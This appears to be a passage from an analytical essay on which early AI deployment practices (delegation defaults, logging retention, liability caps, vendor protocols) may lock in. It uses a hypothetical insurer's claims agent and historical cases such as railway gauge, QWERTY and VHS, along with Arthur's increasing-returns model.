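# Which early AI deployment practices are likely to lock in, and for how long

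## What does it mean for an AI deployment practice to lock in?

A practice is locked in when it persists because replacing it would take more money or effort than the people who could change it are willing to spend, even if they would not choose it if they were starting over. Economists and historians developed the idea from cases such as railway gauges and typewriter keyboards. It applies to AI because companies, hospitals and public offices that deploy AI systems have to decide early how much the system may do unsupervised, what records to keep, who pays when it causes harm, and whose software to build on. Some of these decisions will last only until the next software upgrade, but others may remain in place after the people who made them are gone.

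A deployment practice is a repeated way of using an AI system. A setting, habit, contract, rule or technical format can hold it in place. The practices here fall into four groups. A delegation default is what an AI system may do without asking a person, unless someone changes the setting. A logging norm is the usual practice for what the system records, how long the organisation keeps those records and who may read them. Liability allocation divides the cost of harm among the developer, the deployer (the organisation using the system), the user, the insurer and the victim. A vendor standard is a format, protocol or interface that suppliers set and others build on.

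A hypothetical case shows all four. An insurer installs a claims agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks rather than only answering questions. The agent reads each claim, looks up the policy and pays small claims without an employee reviewing them. The insurer keeps the agent's logs for 30 days. It accepts the vendor's liability cap, a clause limiting what the vendor will pay if the agent causes a loss. It connects the agent to its databases through one vendor's protocol. Probably nobody at the insurer thinks of these as long-term commitments, and the unreviewed payments and 30-day log retention may simply have come with the software.

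| The insurer's choice | Family | Who could change it | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent pays small claims without review | Delegation default | The head of claims | Finding and training people to check again |
| Logs last 30 days | Logging norm | The IT and legal departments | Storage costs, and unease about what longer records might reveal in court |
| The vendor's cap limits its liability | Liability allocation | Insurer and vendor together, at renewal | Other customers have already accepted the same cap |
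| One vendor's protocol links agent and databases | Vendor standard | The vendor, or the insurer by rebuilding its connections | Everything else that already uses the protocol |

### Common, good, costly to leave, impossible to leave

Suppose most insurers keep 30 days of logs. That retention period may also be the right length, expensive to change, or impossible to change. These are separate facts, and people easily confuse them.

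A practice can be common and costly to leave without clearly being good. One example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Puffert, an economic historian, notes that over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, though engineers have usually favoured something broader. George Stephenson knew this gauge from a coal tramway near Newcastle and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, without working out the best width for a new kind of railway. Many engineers today would choose a broader gauge if the choice were open, but they do not think the gains would repay the cost of conversion.

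Railways can change gauge, though. Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its variant in 1892, after more than half a century, and North America moved from six widely used gauges in the 1870s to a continental standard. Spain has kept a variant gauge, which would cost an estimated $5 billion to convert, but conversion costs can fall, and governments sometimes decide to pay them.

Writers on AI do not all use "lock-in" this way. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reserves the term for cases where a past choice effectively rules out the alternatives. That is close to permanence, a much stronger claim that needs its own evidence. The weaker sense fits the insurer better, because the insurer could replace its protocol next year if it were willing to spend enough.

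A good practice can also lock in, and customers can be stuck with something they would have chosen anyway. In the 1980s, JVC's VHS videocassettes drove out Sony's Betamax, and video shops and film rentals helped VHS stay dominant. But the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of lock-in stories, presented substantial evidence that Betamax was not better for home users.

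The phrase "those who could change it" matters in the definition because lock-in can depend on who pays for a change and who gains from it. British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports the historian Scott's estimate that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and returned about 24 percent a year to society. But collieries and others owned the wagons, and the rules obliged the railways either to carry the old ones at set rates or to compensate their owners heavily. Little of the saving would have arrived until most of the old wagons were gone, so the railways had no profitable way to switch. After the Second World War the state nationalised both the railways and the collieries, which changed who paid and who gained. The wagons were then replaced quickly, though the physical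 difficulty of replacing them had not changed much. Another historian, Van Vleck, defends the small wagons as efficient for small deliveries and gives a lower estimate of the gains from replacing them, but that estimate rests largely on the assumption that ownership stayed as it was.

The third column of the table therefore matters as much as the fourth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), drawing on the political scientist Paul Pierson, attributes lock-in less to technical superiority than to coordination, sunk costs, organisational routines and governance arrangements. A cheap technical fix can go unused for years if the person who would pay for it gets none of the benefit.

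Lock-in also differs from path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of past events and not only on present conditions. Durand and Vergne (2010), in *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*, treat path dependence as a process and lock-in as a state that may result from it. The best-known account of how path dependence leads to lock-in is the economist W. Brian Arthur's model, in which small early leads grow.

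### How long a choice stays open, and how long it lasts

The shaping window is the time when people can still change a practice with moderate effort or expense. Persistence is how long the practice lasts after that window closes. Either can be ten or more times as long as the other.

How quickly a practice locks in is a poor guide to how long it will last. The videotape format contest ran from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, and discs displaced the winner some twenty years later. Stephenson chose the gauge of one railway in a single decision, more or less out of habit, and it has lasted nearly two centuries. The insurer's no-review setting might become hard to reverse within months, as the staff who used to check small claims move to other jobs, and still disappear when the next agent arrives with different settings. The division of liability costs could plausibly take years of negotiation,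 disputes and court rulings to settle, and then last for decades.

"Moderate cost" is a loose phrase. For the insurer, it could reasonably mean that one department can make the change out of its ordinary budget, without rebuilding other systems or getting outside firms to agree. By that definition, the window can close for one party but stay open for another. The insurer may have no affordable way to leave its protocol, while the vendor can change the protocol for every customer in one release.

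Practices usually lock in gradually. In their study of path dependence in organisations, Sydow and colleagues (2009) describe self-reinforcing mechanisms that carry an organisation towards lock-in over three stages, and examine how organisations break out. An insurer that has added forty database connections is more locked in than one that has added a single connection using the same protocol, even though neither has made a second decision about the protocol.

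### Collingridge's dilemma

The risk of lock-in is a reason to act early, but David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is hard. While a technology is young, people can control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

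The insurer faces both halves of this problem. In the first month, it cannot know which small claims its agent wrongly pays or refuses. Two years later it may know, but by then it has reassigned its checkers and tied a dozen systems to the protocol. The 30-day log makes matters worse because the insurer is deleting records it could have used to learn that its other choices were mistakes. Logging differs from the other three families because it affects how soon anyone discovers mistakes in the rest.

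Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also notes when it applies the dilemma to AI. He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out wrong, and advised people who cannot foresee that cost to prefer options with low fixed costs. He also advised them to keep alternatives open, proceed in small steps, and choose technologies whose mistakes can be found and repaired quickly and do little damage in the meantime. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. For the insurer, the advice would mean something like running a trial on one type of claim, keeping a second supplier in reserve, and keeping longer logs at the start, when there is most to learn.

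Later history gives a serious reason to doubt the strongest form of Collingridge's dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that Collingridge drew mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s, especially with nuclear power and pollution. Industrial democracies have since brought many such risks under control, which should have been nearly impossible if that form of the dilemma held.

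According to the article, the first half of the dilemma treats two kinds of ignorance as one. A new technology can do harm in a familiar way. A novel engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits pollutants that chemists already understand. Even in these cases regulators acted late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they did act, and their arguments got easier to win as the harm grew and the remedies got cheaper. In civil aviation and nuclear power, where rare disasters are hard to predict, operators made up for weak knowledge with redundant equipment, training and strict routines.

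This probably helps only partly with the insurer's AI. The article names artificial intelligence among the "weakly defined" technologies that remain hard to govern because their risks depend so heavily on how people use them. Insurers know how to look for overpayment, fraud and wrongful refusal, which human clerks also cause. They are less familiar with an error that the same model repeats across many firms at once. Catching up late is also reassuring only if the damage in the meantime is bearable, and the article attaches a similar condition to its environmental successes.

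Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This makes the dilemma hard to apply, because without dates it fits almost any history. An estimate of the shaping window's length can at least be tested against events.

### Telling lock-in from merit

Every insurer could still be using the same protocol in ten years because it works, so its survival alone would not prove lock-in. For this reason, Durand and Vergne want researchers to rely less on historical case studies and more on simulations, experiments and counterfactuals. It is more useful to ask what the same insurers would do if they were choosing afresh, or if leaving became easy.

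Health insurance provides an unusually clear example of lock-in. *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (Handel, 2014) describes a six-year study of about 8,000 employees at a large American firm. Midway through, the employer replaced most of the available plans and made everyone choose again. The following year, the more comprehensive cover cost $2,000 more relative to the alternatives. Handel compared two groups of about 1,500 people with almost identical demographics: employees who joined that year and chose at the new prices, and employees who had joined a year earlier and would keep their old plan unless they acted. The newcomers were much less likely to take comprehensive cover, although they should have picked it about as often if its merits explained why the earlier group stayed.

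Handel estimated that employees lost $2,032 a year on average by staying put, but a later study suggests that this figure is not the cost of switching. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) studied low-income members of Medicare's drug insurance programme in the United States, which gives new members a randomly chosen plan unless they pick one. Because these plans were assigned at random, their merits could not explain which members started in them. 84% of members began in the random plan, and after five years only 45% had ever opted out, although they could switch in any month. When a plan became too expensive for the subsidy, the programme moved its members to another random plan by default, and the rate of switching jumped from close to 0% to 97%.

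The members were not weighing the pros and cons of switching in the ordinary way. Those whose new plan fitted their prescriptions worst cut their drug consumption by 12.6%, against 4.3% for those with better-fitting plans, yet they were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make an active choice than people with the best fit. This is inertia, because people stayed even though leaving was easy. Inertia looks like lock-in from outside, but it has a different remedy. Making it even easier to leave would have done little for these members, while changing the default moved nearly all of them. A company with a procurement department should be less passive than these members, but how much less is an open question for settings that nobody in the company is responsible for reviewing.

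Similar comparisons would work for the claims agent. A researcher could offer the same products at the same prices to insurers installing an agent for the first time and to insurers of similar size that installed one two years ago. If the new users choose review of small claims and the older users do not, something other than merit is keeping the older users from changing. The researcher could then make leaving cheap, say by having a rival vendor pay for the move. Firms that leave at that point were locked in. Firms that stay but accept a new setting when the vendor changes the default were inert. If firms have to choose from a blank form and pick the old practice again, merit is the better explanation.

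The comparison with newcomers does not work for vendor standards. A new railway nearly always took the gauge of the lines it connected to, even when its engineers preferred another, so agreement between newcomers and incumbents was not evidence of the gauge's merit. Choices made where there was no established line to join are better evidence. Puffert recounts that from the late 1830s, builders in new regions of Europe, the Americas, South Asia and Australia adopted broader gauges in a wave. But those choices reflected what engineers then believed, which was partly wrong, since changes in locomotive design soon removed much of the broad gauge's advantage. For the insurer's protocol, the firms to watch would be those with no existing connections and no partners to match. If they choose something else, the protocol's popularity among everyone else is weak evidence that it is the best one.

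## How can an early accident become a lasting standard?

Suppose two protocols for connecting AI agents to databases come out at about the same time. Half of all insurers prefer protocol A and half prefer B, because of the systems they already run. If each protocol becomes more useful as more firms adopt it, one of them may still end up with every new customer, and nobody can tell in advance which.

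In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) worked out how an early accident can become a lasting standard in a deliberately simple market. More than 13,000 later works cite the paper, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*. Critics of lock-in also start from its numbers.

### The model in numbers

In a simple model of adoption, people choose between two options one at a time, in random order. Each person's old system has just failed, so they can't wait to see which option wins. They choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keep it permanently. In the figures that Puffert adapts from Arthur, an option with no adopters yet is worth 10 units to people who prefer it and 8 to people who prefer the other. Each earlier adoption of an option adds 0.1 to its value for everybody.

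Early adopters choose the option they lean towards. Suppose A has 50 adoptions and B has 35. Someone who leans towards B would get 13 units from A (8 from the option itself and 5 from its earlier adoptions) and 13.5 from B (10 and 3.5), so they take B. If A reaches 55 adoptions while B stays at 35, both are worth 13.5 to this person. If ties go to the leader, they now take A. Everyone who arrives later also takes A, whatever their leanings, so A's lead can only grow.

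Here, the contest ends when the lead reaches *a*, regardless of the totals. That threshold is the preference gap divided by the return per adoption, or 2 / 0.1 = 20.

Until then the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, with equal probability, because half of all adopters lean each way. This is a random walk with a barrier at +20, where A wins, and another at −20, where B wins. It works like a betting game between two players who each start with £20 and stake £1 on every toss of a coin until one of them is broke. *Gambler’s ruin*, a set of university lecture notes, derives the chance of winning that game and its average length. If *h* is A's present lead, the results become:

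- chance that A wins = (*a* + *h*) / 2*a*
- average number of adoptions before the contest ends = *a*² − *h*²

The next arrival will move the lead from *h* to *h* + 1 or *h* − 1, so the chance of winning from *h* is halfway between the chances from those two positions. The chance must therefore rise in a straight line from 0 at −*a* to 1 at +*a*. The average length is found the same way, except that one adoption is added for the arrival itself.

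| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average adoptions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 5 | 62.5% | 375 |
| 10 | 75% | 300 |
| 15 | 87.5% | 175 |
| 19 | 97.5% | 39 |

When one side leads by 10, halfway to the barrier, the other side still has a one-in-four chance of winning, and the contest lasts another 300 adoptions on average. The length varies widely, though. When the two sides start level, about one contest in ten ends within roughly 100 adoptions, and about one in ten runs past 800. Anyone planning to step in around the 200th adoption would quite often be too late.

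### How long the contest stays open

The average length depends on the square of *a*, so it is very sensitive to the strength of the returns. If each adoption adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, *a* falls to 10 and a level contest lasts 100 adoptions, a quarter as long. If each adds only 0.05, it lasts 1,600. *Competing Technologies* (2010) shows the same sensitivity in a simulation of Arthur's model. Lock-in occurred in every run at the original settings, but with the returns halved, it often did not occur among 10,000 adopters.

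The model counts time in adoptions, so converting to calendar time means dividing the number of adoptions by the adoption rate. For example, 400 adoptions take 40 months at ten a month, and four weeks at a hundred a week. Adoption usually speeds up, which makes the time left easy to overestimate. Suppose 50 firms adopt in the first year and the number of new adopters doubles every year. After two years only 150 of the 400 adoptions have happened, so the contest still looks early, but the other 250 will take less than 14 months.

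A single purchase can also count as many adoptions. If one buyer installs the same option at 20 sites, that can be enough to end a level contest. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) describes something similar. The US Navy adopted light-water reactors early for submarines and developed them heavily. When a market for civilian power appeared, light water already had a large head start, and it became entrenched before other designs were ready. Cowan reports that engineers consider it inferior to some of those designs. In the model's terms, the civilian contest began with *h* well above zero, for reasons that had little to do with power stations.

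### How much is really left to chance?

Chance matters less than the word "accident" suggests, unless the options are closely matched. The 50% in the table depends on adopters dividing exactly evenly. If 52 in every 100 lean towards A, the formula for an unfair game gives A an 83% chance from a level start, and with 55 in every 100 the chance rises to 98%. Strength of preference also matters, even when adopters divide evenly. If A's supporters prefer it by 4 units and B's supporters prefer theirs by only 2, B needs a lead of 40 to win while A needs 20, so A wins two times in three.

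Stronger returns leave more to chance because one option locks in sooner. With returns of 0.2 per adoption, the option that 55% of adopters prefer wins only 88% of the time. *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a thesis in which a central authority chooses between technologies that improve with use, found a similar pattern in simulations. The stronger the learning effects, the sooner one option locked in and the more likely it was to be the inferior one. This could happen even though the authority controlled every choice, probably because it learns about an option mainly by using it and can't use the other in the same period.

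Sometimes neither option wins outright. Suppose the benefit of choosing what others have chosen stops growing after 15 adoptions, at 1.5 units. Someone who prefers B by 2 units will then never choose A, however popular it gets, so both options survive. *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence* argues more generally that the outcome depends on how strong increasing returns are relative to the differences among adopters. It also finds that markets settle more slowly when heading for a stable split than for a monopoly, so conditions often change before market shares settle. For AI, where conditions change every few months, this slow settling may matter more than the barriers.

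### The cost of turning back

Once A's lead passes 20, every new adopter adds one to it and raises the payment needed to persuade someone to choose B by 0.1. At a lead of 30, an adopter who leans towards B would want just over 1 unit to choose it. At a lead of 120, they would want 10 units, as much as B was worth to them at the beginning. Lock-in therefore costs almost nothing to reverse at first, and the shaping window closes gradually after A has won.

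*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), a working paper with an early version of the model, concluded that small subsidies to the losing option would not re-establish it. Large subsidies would swing the market to that option and drive out the former winner. A government that wanted both options to survive would have to keep adjusting the subsidies.

### When the worse option wins

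So far neither option has been better for everyone. In Arthur's second table, everyone has the same tastes, so chance plays no part. Everyone initially gets 10 units from A and 4 from B, but A's payoff rises by 0.1 each time someone adopts A, and B's rises by 0.3 each time someone adopts B.

| Earlier adoptions of the option | Value of A | Value of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
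| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first adopter takes A because it is worth 10 units and B is worth 4. That adoption raises A's value to 10.1, so the next adopter takes A too. Nobody ever takes B, so its value stays at 4. After 90 adoptions, people are getting 19 units from A when they could have been getting 31 from B if everyone had chosen it, even though each adopter took the option that was worth more at the time.

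This result depends on three assumptions that Arthur states. Adopters consider only present payoffs. Neither option has a sponsor, meaning an owner who can promote it or cut its price. Adopters also never change their choice once they have made it.

A sponsor would change the result. B's owner could pay the first adopter 6 units to make up the difference, the second 5.7, and so on. After 20 adoptions B would be worth 10 units, as much as an unused A, and the payments could stop. They would total 63 units, which the owner could recover later by charging more, since B would soon be worth far more than A. This is Liebowitz and Margolis's main objection to Arthur's argument. But the cost depends on when the sponsor starts. If A already has 90 adoptions, B's owner has to bring in about 50 customers to match it, which costs roughly 380 units.

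The sponsor also has to know that B will improve faster. Puffert replies to the critics that, with a new technology, suppliers and adopters may both believe at first that A will stay ahead. The table shows how B will improve, which nobody knew in the early years of any real technology.

Arthur notes that adopters' rational expectations can strengthen the tendency to lock in. If people expect A to win, they will join it before its lead reaches 20, because they take future adopters into account. Owners can also use this by persuading customers that the contest is already over.

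*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's payoffs to a case in which wider adoption also does damage. It defines the value of delegating work to AI as the quality of the results divided by the effort they take, plus a gain *r* for each person who does the same. Quality falls as delegation spreads, because errors go unnoticed and people get worse at judging the output. Delegation can still become more attractive while the work deteriorates, as long as *r* is larger than the loss in quality per unit of effort that each new user causes. Whether real offices meet this condition has to be measured.

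### What happens if people can choose again?

Arthur's assumption that adopters are stuck with the version they bought fits AI less well than his other assumptions. Organisations often replace or upgrade AI systems, though an upgrade may not update everything. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, uses a parameter ρ for the share of later technical progress that an installed system captures. ρ is high for modular systems and low where upgrading means re-engineering, changing vendors, redesigning the workflow or repairing controls.

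In Arthur's model, frequent upgrades don't by themselves prevent lock-in when people choose one at a time. Suppose A leads by 50 and each adopter in turn gets a free chance to choose again. Even those who lean towards B find A worth more, so the remaining B users switch and A's lead grows. B could win only if a large group moved at once, or if a better version of B outweighed A's lead.

The insurer with the claims agent can change its 30-day log retention at the next upgrade, regardless of what other insurers do. Its protocol is harder to change, because everyone it deals with may still be using the old one.

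### What holds a practice in place

Arthur's model explains how one option gets ahead, but it explains little about why leaving that option would be hard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used the QWERTY keyboard to illustrate three conditions that together can lock in a practice. Whether a better keyboard lost to QWERTY is disputed, but the conditions don't depend on the answer.

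The first condition is technical interrelatedness, the need for parts of a system to fit each other. A typewriter was useful to an office only if the office could hire typists who knew its layout. The second is increasing returns. Every office that bought QWERTY machines gave learners another reason to learn QWERTY, and every typist who learned it gave offices another reason to buy those machines. The third is quasi-irreversible investment, spending that is hard to recover or put to another use, which in this case was the typists' training.

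The early lead that led to QWERTY's lock-in was small. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and dates the lock-in to the mid-1890s. During those years it became cheaper to build a typewriter with any layout and more expensive to retrain the growing number of typists. The main makers of rival machines therefore adapted to the typists, and between 1895 and 1905 they began to offer QWERTY as an option in place of their own keyboard. Software is becoming cheap to rewrite, so AI vendors may similarly adapt their products to whatever their customers' staff and auditors are used to.

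Durable equipment on its own is a weak cause of lock-in. As Puffert points out, old machinery may stay in use because its owner has already paid for it, but only until it wears out. Interrelatedness, the need for parts to work together, can make a practice last longer. A railway that replaces a worn-out locomotive needs one that fits the existing track, and when the track wears out, the new track has to fit the locomotives. The gauge therefore remains even after all the original equipment has been replaced.

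Early practices can become lasting standards within organisations too. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) compares an organisation's channels and codes for passing on information to durable machinery. An organisation's rules also have to be consistent with each other, which limits how far anyone can change one alone. And people coordinate by precedent, doing what they did last time because they expect others to do the same. The claims agent's log format could become a code of this kind once the fraud team, the auditors and the complaints office all read it.

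### Why laws and public rules are stickier still

Some AI practices will end up in statutes, court rulings and regulators' guidance. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) argues that increasing returns are common in politics and that reversing course is harder there than in markets.

Political action usually requires many people to act together, so people support whatever they expect to succeed. Laws bind even those who dislike them, and people and firms invest in skills and relationships that suit the existing law. Those in power can use their authority to rewrite the rules in their own favour. It is also hard to tell when a policy is failing, because politics has no measure like price or profit.

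Markets have ways to correct a bad path that politics mostly lacks. A badly run firm may lose customers to a rival, but a badly designed agency rarely has one. Elected politicians also face the drawbacks of a change now, while the benefits arrive under their successors. Pierson quotes David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Legislators also deliberately make rules hard to repeal, either to constrain their opponents or to make their own promises believable.

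Pierson's evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that at some time enrolled at least 1% of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least 50 years. That persistence is impressive, but the study covers only groups that grew very large, and some may have lasted because members still liked them.

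Governments can also order everyone to switch at once, which is difficult to arrange through a market. Pierson gives Britain's adoption of the metric system as a modest example, because switching was fairly cheap and the main problem was getting everyone to do it together. Similarly, an insurer might wait years for its industry to leave a poor protocol, while a regulator could conceivably get everyone to leave by setting one deadline. But if the same regulator writes 30-day logs into a rule, changing a setting that one IT department could have changed now requires a new rule.

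### Five questions to ask of any practice

These theories suggest five things to find out about a practice before guessing how long it will last, but not how much weight to give each one.

1. **Does its value rise with others' use?** If not, there is no barrier of the kind in Arthur's model, and different organisations can go on doing different things. If it does, the contest may be short, and the stronger the effect the shorter it will be.

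2. **Must several parties move together to change it?** The insurer can lengthen its log retention alone. Changing the liability cap takes the vendor's agreement, and leaving a shared protocol may take a whole industry.

3. **Do skills, code or evidence become tied to it?** Typists' training did this for QWERTY. With AI it could be staff who know one vendor's tools, software written around one interface, or years of test results that apply only to one way of working. The cost of leaving then grows even if nobody else adopts the practice.

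4. **Does someone profit from defending it?** An owner can cut prices, talk up the practice's prospects or lobby for a rule that protects it. It is worth asking who would profit from replacing it as well, because a rival with enough money can reopen a contest that adopters would have left closed.

5. **Is it chosen again at each upgrade?** A practice that somebody has to choose afresh every year or two has regular chances to disappear. But if the upgrade carries the old setting over automatically, nobody has really chosen again, and if changing it takes several parties, one organisation's upgrade won't be enough.

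## Do the tests bear the theory out?

Arthur's model shows that a worse option can win and then keep its place. It can't show how often that happens, and critics of path dependence think it almost never does. Much of the argument has been about the QWERTY keyboard, which David chose as an example in 1985. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to the main alternative. Economists have since run laboratory experiments to try to produce lock-in, and marketing researchers have looked for it in software sales.

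### The keyboard

In David's account, Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arrived at the QWERTY layout while trying to reduce jams in the typewriter he had built. Its typebars, the metal strips carrying the letters, jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. Sholes spent about six years improving the machine and rearranged its keys by trial and error. The arms maker Remington took on the manufacturing in 1873. During the 1880s other inventors found ways to avoid the jams altogether, and some of their machines came with the Ideal keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words.

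David thinks QWERTY won anyway because of touch typing. The method appeared in the late 1880s, and its inventors developed it on Remington's keyboard. That gave QWERTY a lead in trained typists. Employers had little reason to teach a different layout, since a typist could take the skill to another firm.

August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David's article reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that the cost of retraining typists on it would be recovered within ten days of full-time work. This figure weakens David's case. If it was right, an employer would come out ahead even if the typist left after a month, so the fear of losing trained staff couldn't explain why firms didn't retrain their typists. Either thousands of employers ignored an almost free gain for decades, or the figure was wrong.

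It was probably wrong. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that Lieutenant Commander Dvorak ran the Navy study and wrote it up while holding a patent that would have earned licence fees if the results had persuaded people. In 1956 the US government's General Services Administration published a test of 20 typists led by Earl Strong. The typists on Dvorak's layout were less accurate, and Strong found no case for switching. Dvorak's supporters say that Strong had a personal grudge against Dvorak and had publicly opposed new keyboards before the test, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

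Other estimates are much smaller than the Navy's. Liebowitz and Margolis cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both layouts and found Dvorak 4 percent faster. The ergonomics specialist Donald Norman, whom Puffert consulted, estimates that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient.

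If retraining takes a typist 100 hours, a 4 percent gain would recover that time only after 2,500 hours of continuous typing, which is more than a year of full-time work. A 10 percent gain would take 1,000 hours. A firm whose staff typed all day and stayed for years might benefit, but most people who know QWERTY are probably right to keep it. Liebowitz and Margolis mainly wanted to establish this point, and Puffert accepts it.

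Liebowitz and Margolis did much less to explain how QWERTY won. Puffert notes that they attacked a popular story in which a single typing contest decided the outcome, by showing that typists on other keyboards also won well-known contests. But David had claimed only that the contest helped show that touch typing worked, at a time when schools taught it only on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that makers of rival machines could have trained typists for their customers. They gave no evidence that any maker did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant, and the explanation of its early success depends largely on whether any did.

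Galbraith and Kay argue that QWERTY was good engineering from the start. They worked through about 600 letters, patent papers and business records, mostly from the files of Sholes's partner, James Densmore. The typebars on the early machine hung in a ring, and jams happened between neighbouring bars. Sholes had too many letters to keep them all apart, so he put two side by side only if they rarely occur together in English. A typist copying the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would strike neighbouring bars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine.

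A sixteenfold difference is hard to attribute to luck. Galbraith and Kay's explanation of why nobody noticed sooner is weaker. They think Sholes and Densmore patented the machinery and kept the letter principle as a trade secret. But the surviving correspondence contains little about keyboard design, and Galbraith and Kay treat that as evidence of secrecy.

They also conclude that QWERTY's survival isn't a case of path dependence, which doesn't seem to follow. One of their reasons is that QWERTY lets typists alternate hands on common letter groups, but they checked only the ten most common pairs and five most common triples. They also point out that people can now rearrange a computer keyboard in software and almost nobody does. Software removes the cost of new hardware but not the effort of relearning to type, which was the important obstacle in David's account. Their main finding fits path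 dependence quite well. Sholes chose a layout to suit a ring of typebars, and people kept using it after the ring was gone.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, had already explained that a "historical accident" can be rational and even predictable. It only has to come from causes unrelated to what people later care about, as typewriter jamming in 1873 is unrelated to typing on a laptop.

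### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that they think other economists conflate, and illustrate them with imaginary versions of the videotape contest.

- **First degree.** VHS and Betamax are equally good, and chance decides which one everybody uses. History matters, but nobody loses by it.
- **Second degree.** The winner later turns out to be worse, but people couldn't have known that when they chose. They may regret the result, and it is now expensive to change.
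- **Third degree.** A better arrangement is available at a cost lower than its benefits, or was at the time, and somebody knows this. People still end up with the worse one.

Only the third degree conflicts with standard economics, because it is the only one in which people pass up an available gain. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this can last, because anyone who knows of a better option can buy the rights to it cheaply and sponsor it at a profit. For the error to persist, everyone who knows of the better option has to pass up that profit, and buyers have to know only what they would get from adopting today. Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of organising a move. If persuading everyone to switch costs more than switching would gain, they regard staying put as efficient.

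The real videotape contest supports them up to a point. Sony had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years after launching Betamax in 1975. Its cassette held one hour of recording, while JVC's larger VHS cassette held two. When the American firm RCA asked for a machine that could record a football game, JVC's parent company, Matsushita, had a four-hour version working six weeks later. RCA began selling it in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. Sony's head start didn't protect it because buyers could see the difference in recording time and cared about it.

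Puffert adds evidence from Cusumano and colleagues that Arthur's mechanism also operated. Manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to win. VHS first took the lead because of a real advantage, and imitation then helped enlarge that lead.

In 1999, David replied that his critics' reasoning is circular. In effect, they hold that markets can't get stuck because, if they did, markets would fix it. He was answering the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. He also objected to having to prove that the losses are large when the critics had never shown that they are small.

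McCloskey's question is fairer than David allowed. A company that large could have retrained its own typists without waiting for anyone else, so its failure to do so is some evidence that the gain was small. The charge of circularity is stronger when no single buyer can collect the gain, as with the insurer's protocol.

Because foresight is imperfect, as Puffert points out, most of the cases that supporters of path dependence cite are second-degree. The builders of the first railways, for instance, didn't foresee a continental network. David argued in 1987 that lock-in may even come before anyone has found out what the alternatives are worth. On this view, Liebowitz and Margolis have refuted a claim that the other side hardly made. That is mostly right, although David's ten-day figure did imply that a cheap remedy was available and that nobody was using it.

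The British coal wagons are hard to classify. Puffert thinks they may be a third-degree case, since replacing them would have saved so much. But that depends on whether the savings would have covered the cost of changing the ownership rules, which the historian who estimated the savings didn't address. If the wagons are a second-degree case, Puffert says, that category deserves more attention than the critics give it.

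The degrees of path dependence matter less than the dispute suggests for predicting how long a practice will last. Liebowitz and Margolis agree that people stay with things because leaving is expensive, but deny that this is a waste somebody could profitably end. An insurer that keeps a poor protocol for fifteen years because switching would cost too much has made a second-degree mistake at worst, but the protocol has still lasted fifteen years. Their argument does help predict who might get people to switch. A company that can own the better option and charge for it has a reason to pay people to move, but it is harder to see who would pay insurers to keep better logs.

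### Lock-in in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which option is better, so there is no dispute about it. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, had groups of four people choose between two platforms. Each group contained two pairs, like two buyers and two sellers. Players earned more if members of the other pair joined the same platform and usually less if their own partner did, since the partner was a competitor. They also paid an access fee.

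Each contest lasted 15 rounds. Only one platform was open for the first five, and after that players could choose a platform every round. If all four players were on the worse platform, anyone who switched alone would have nobody to trade with, so under standard theory they could stay there indefinitely.

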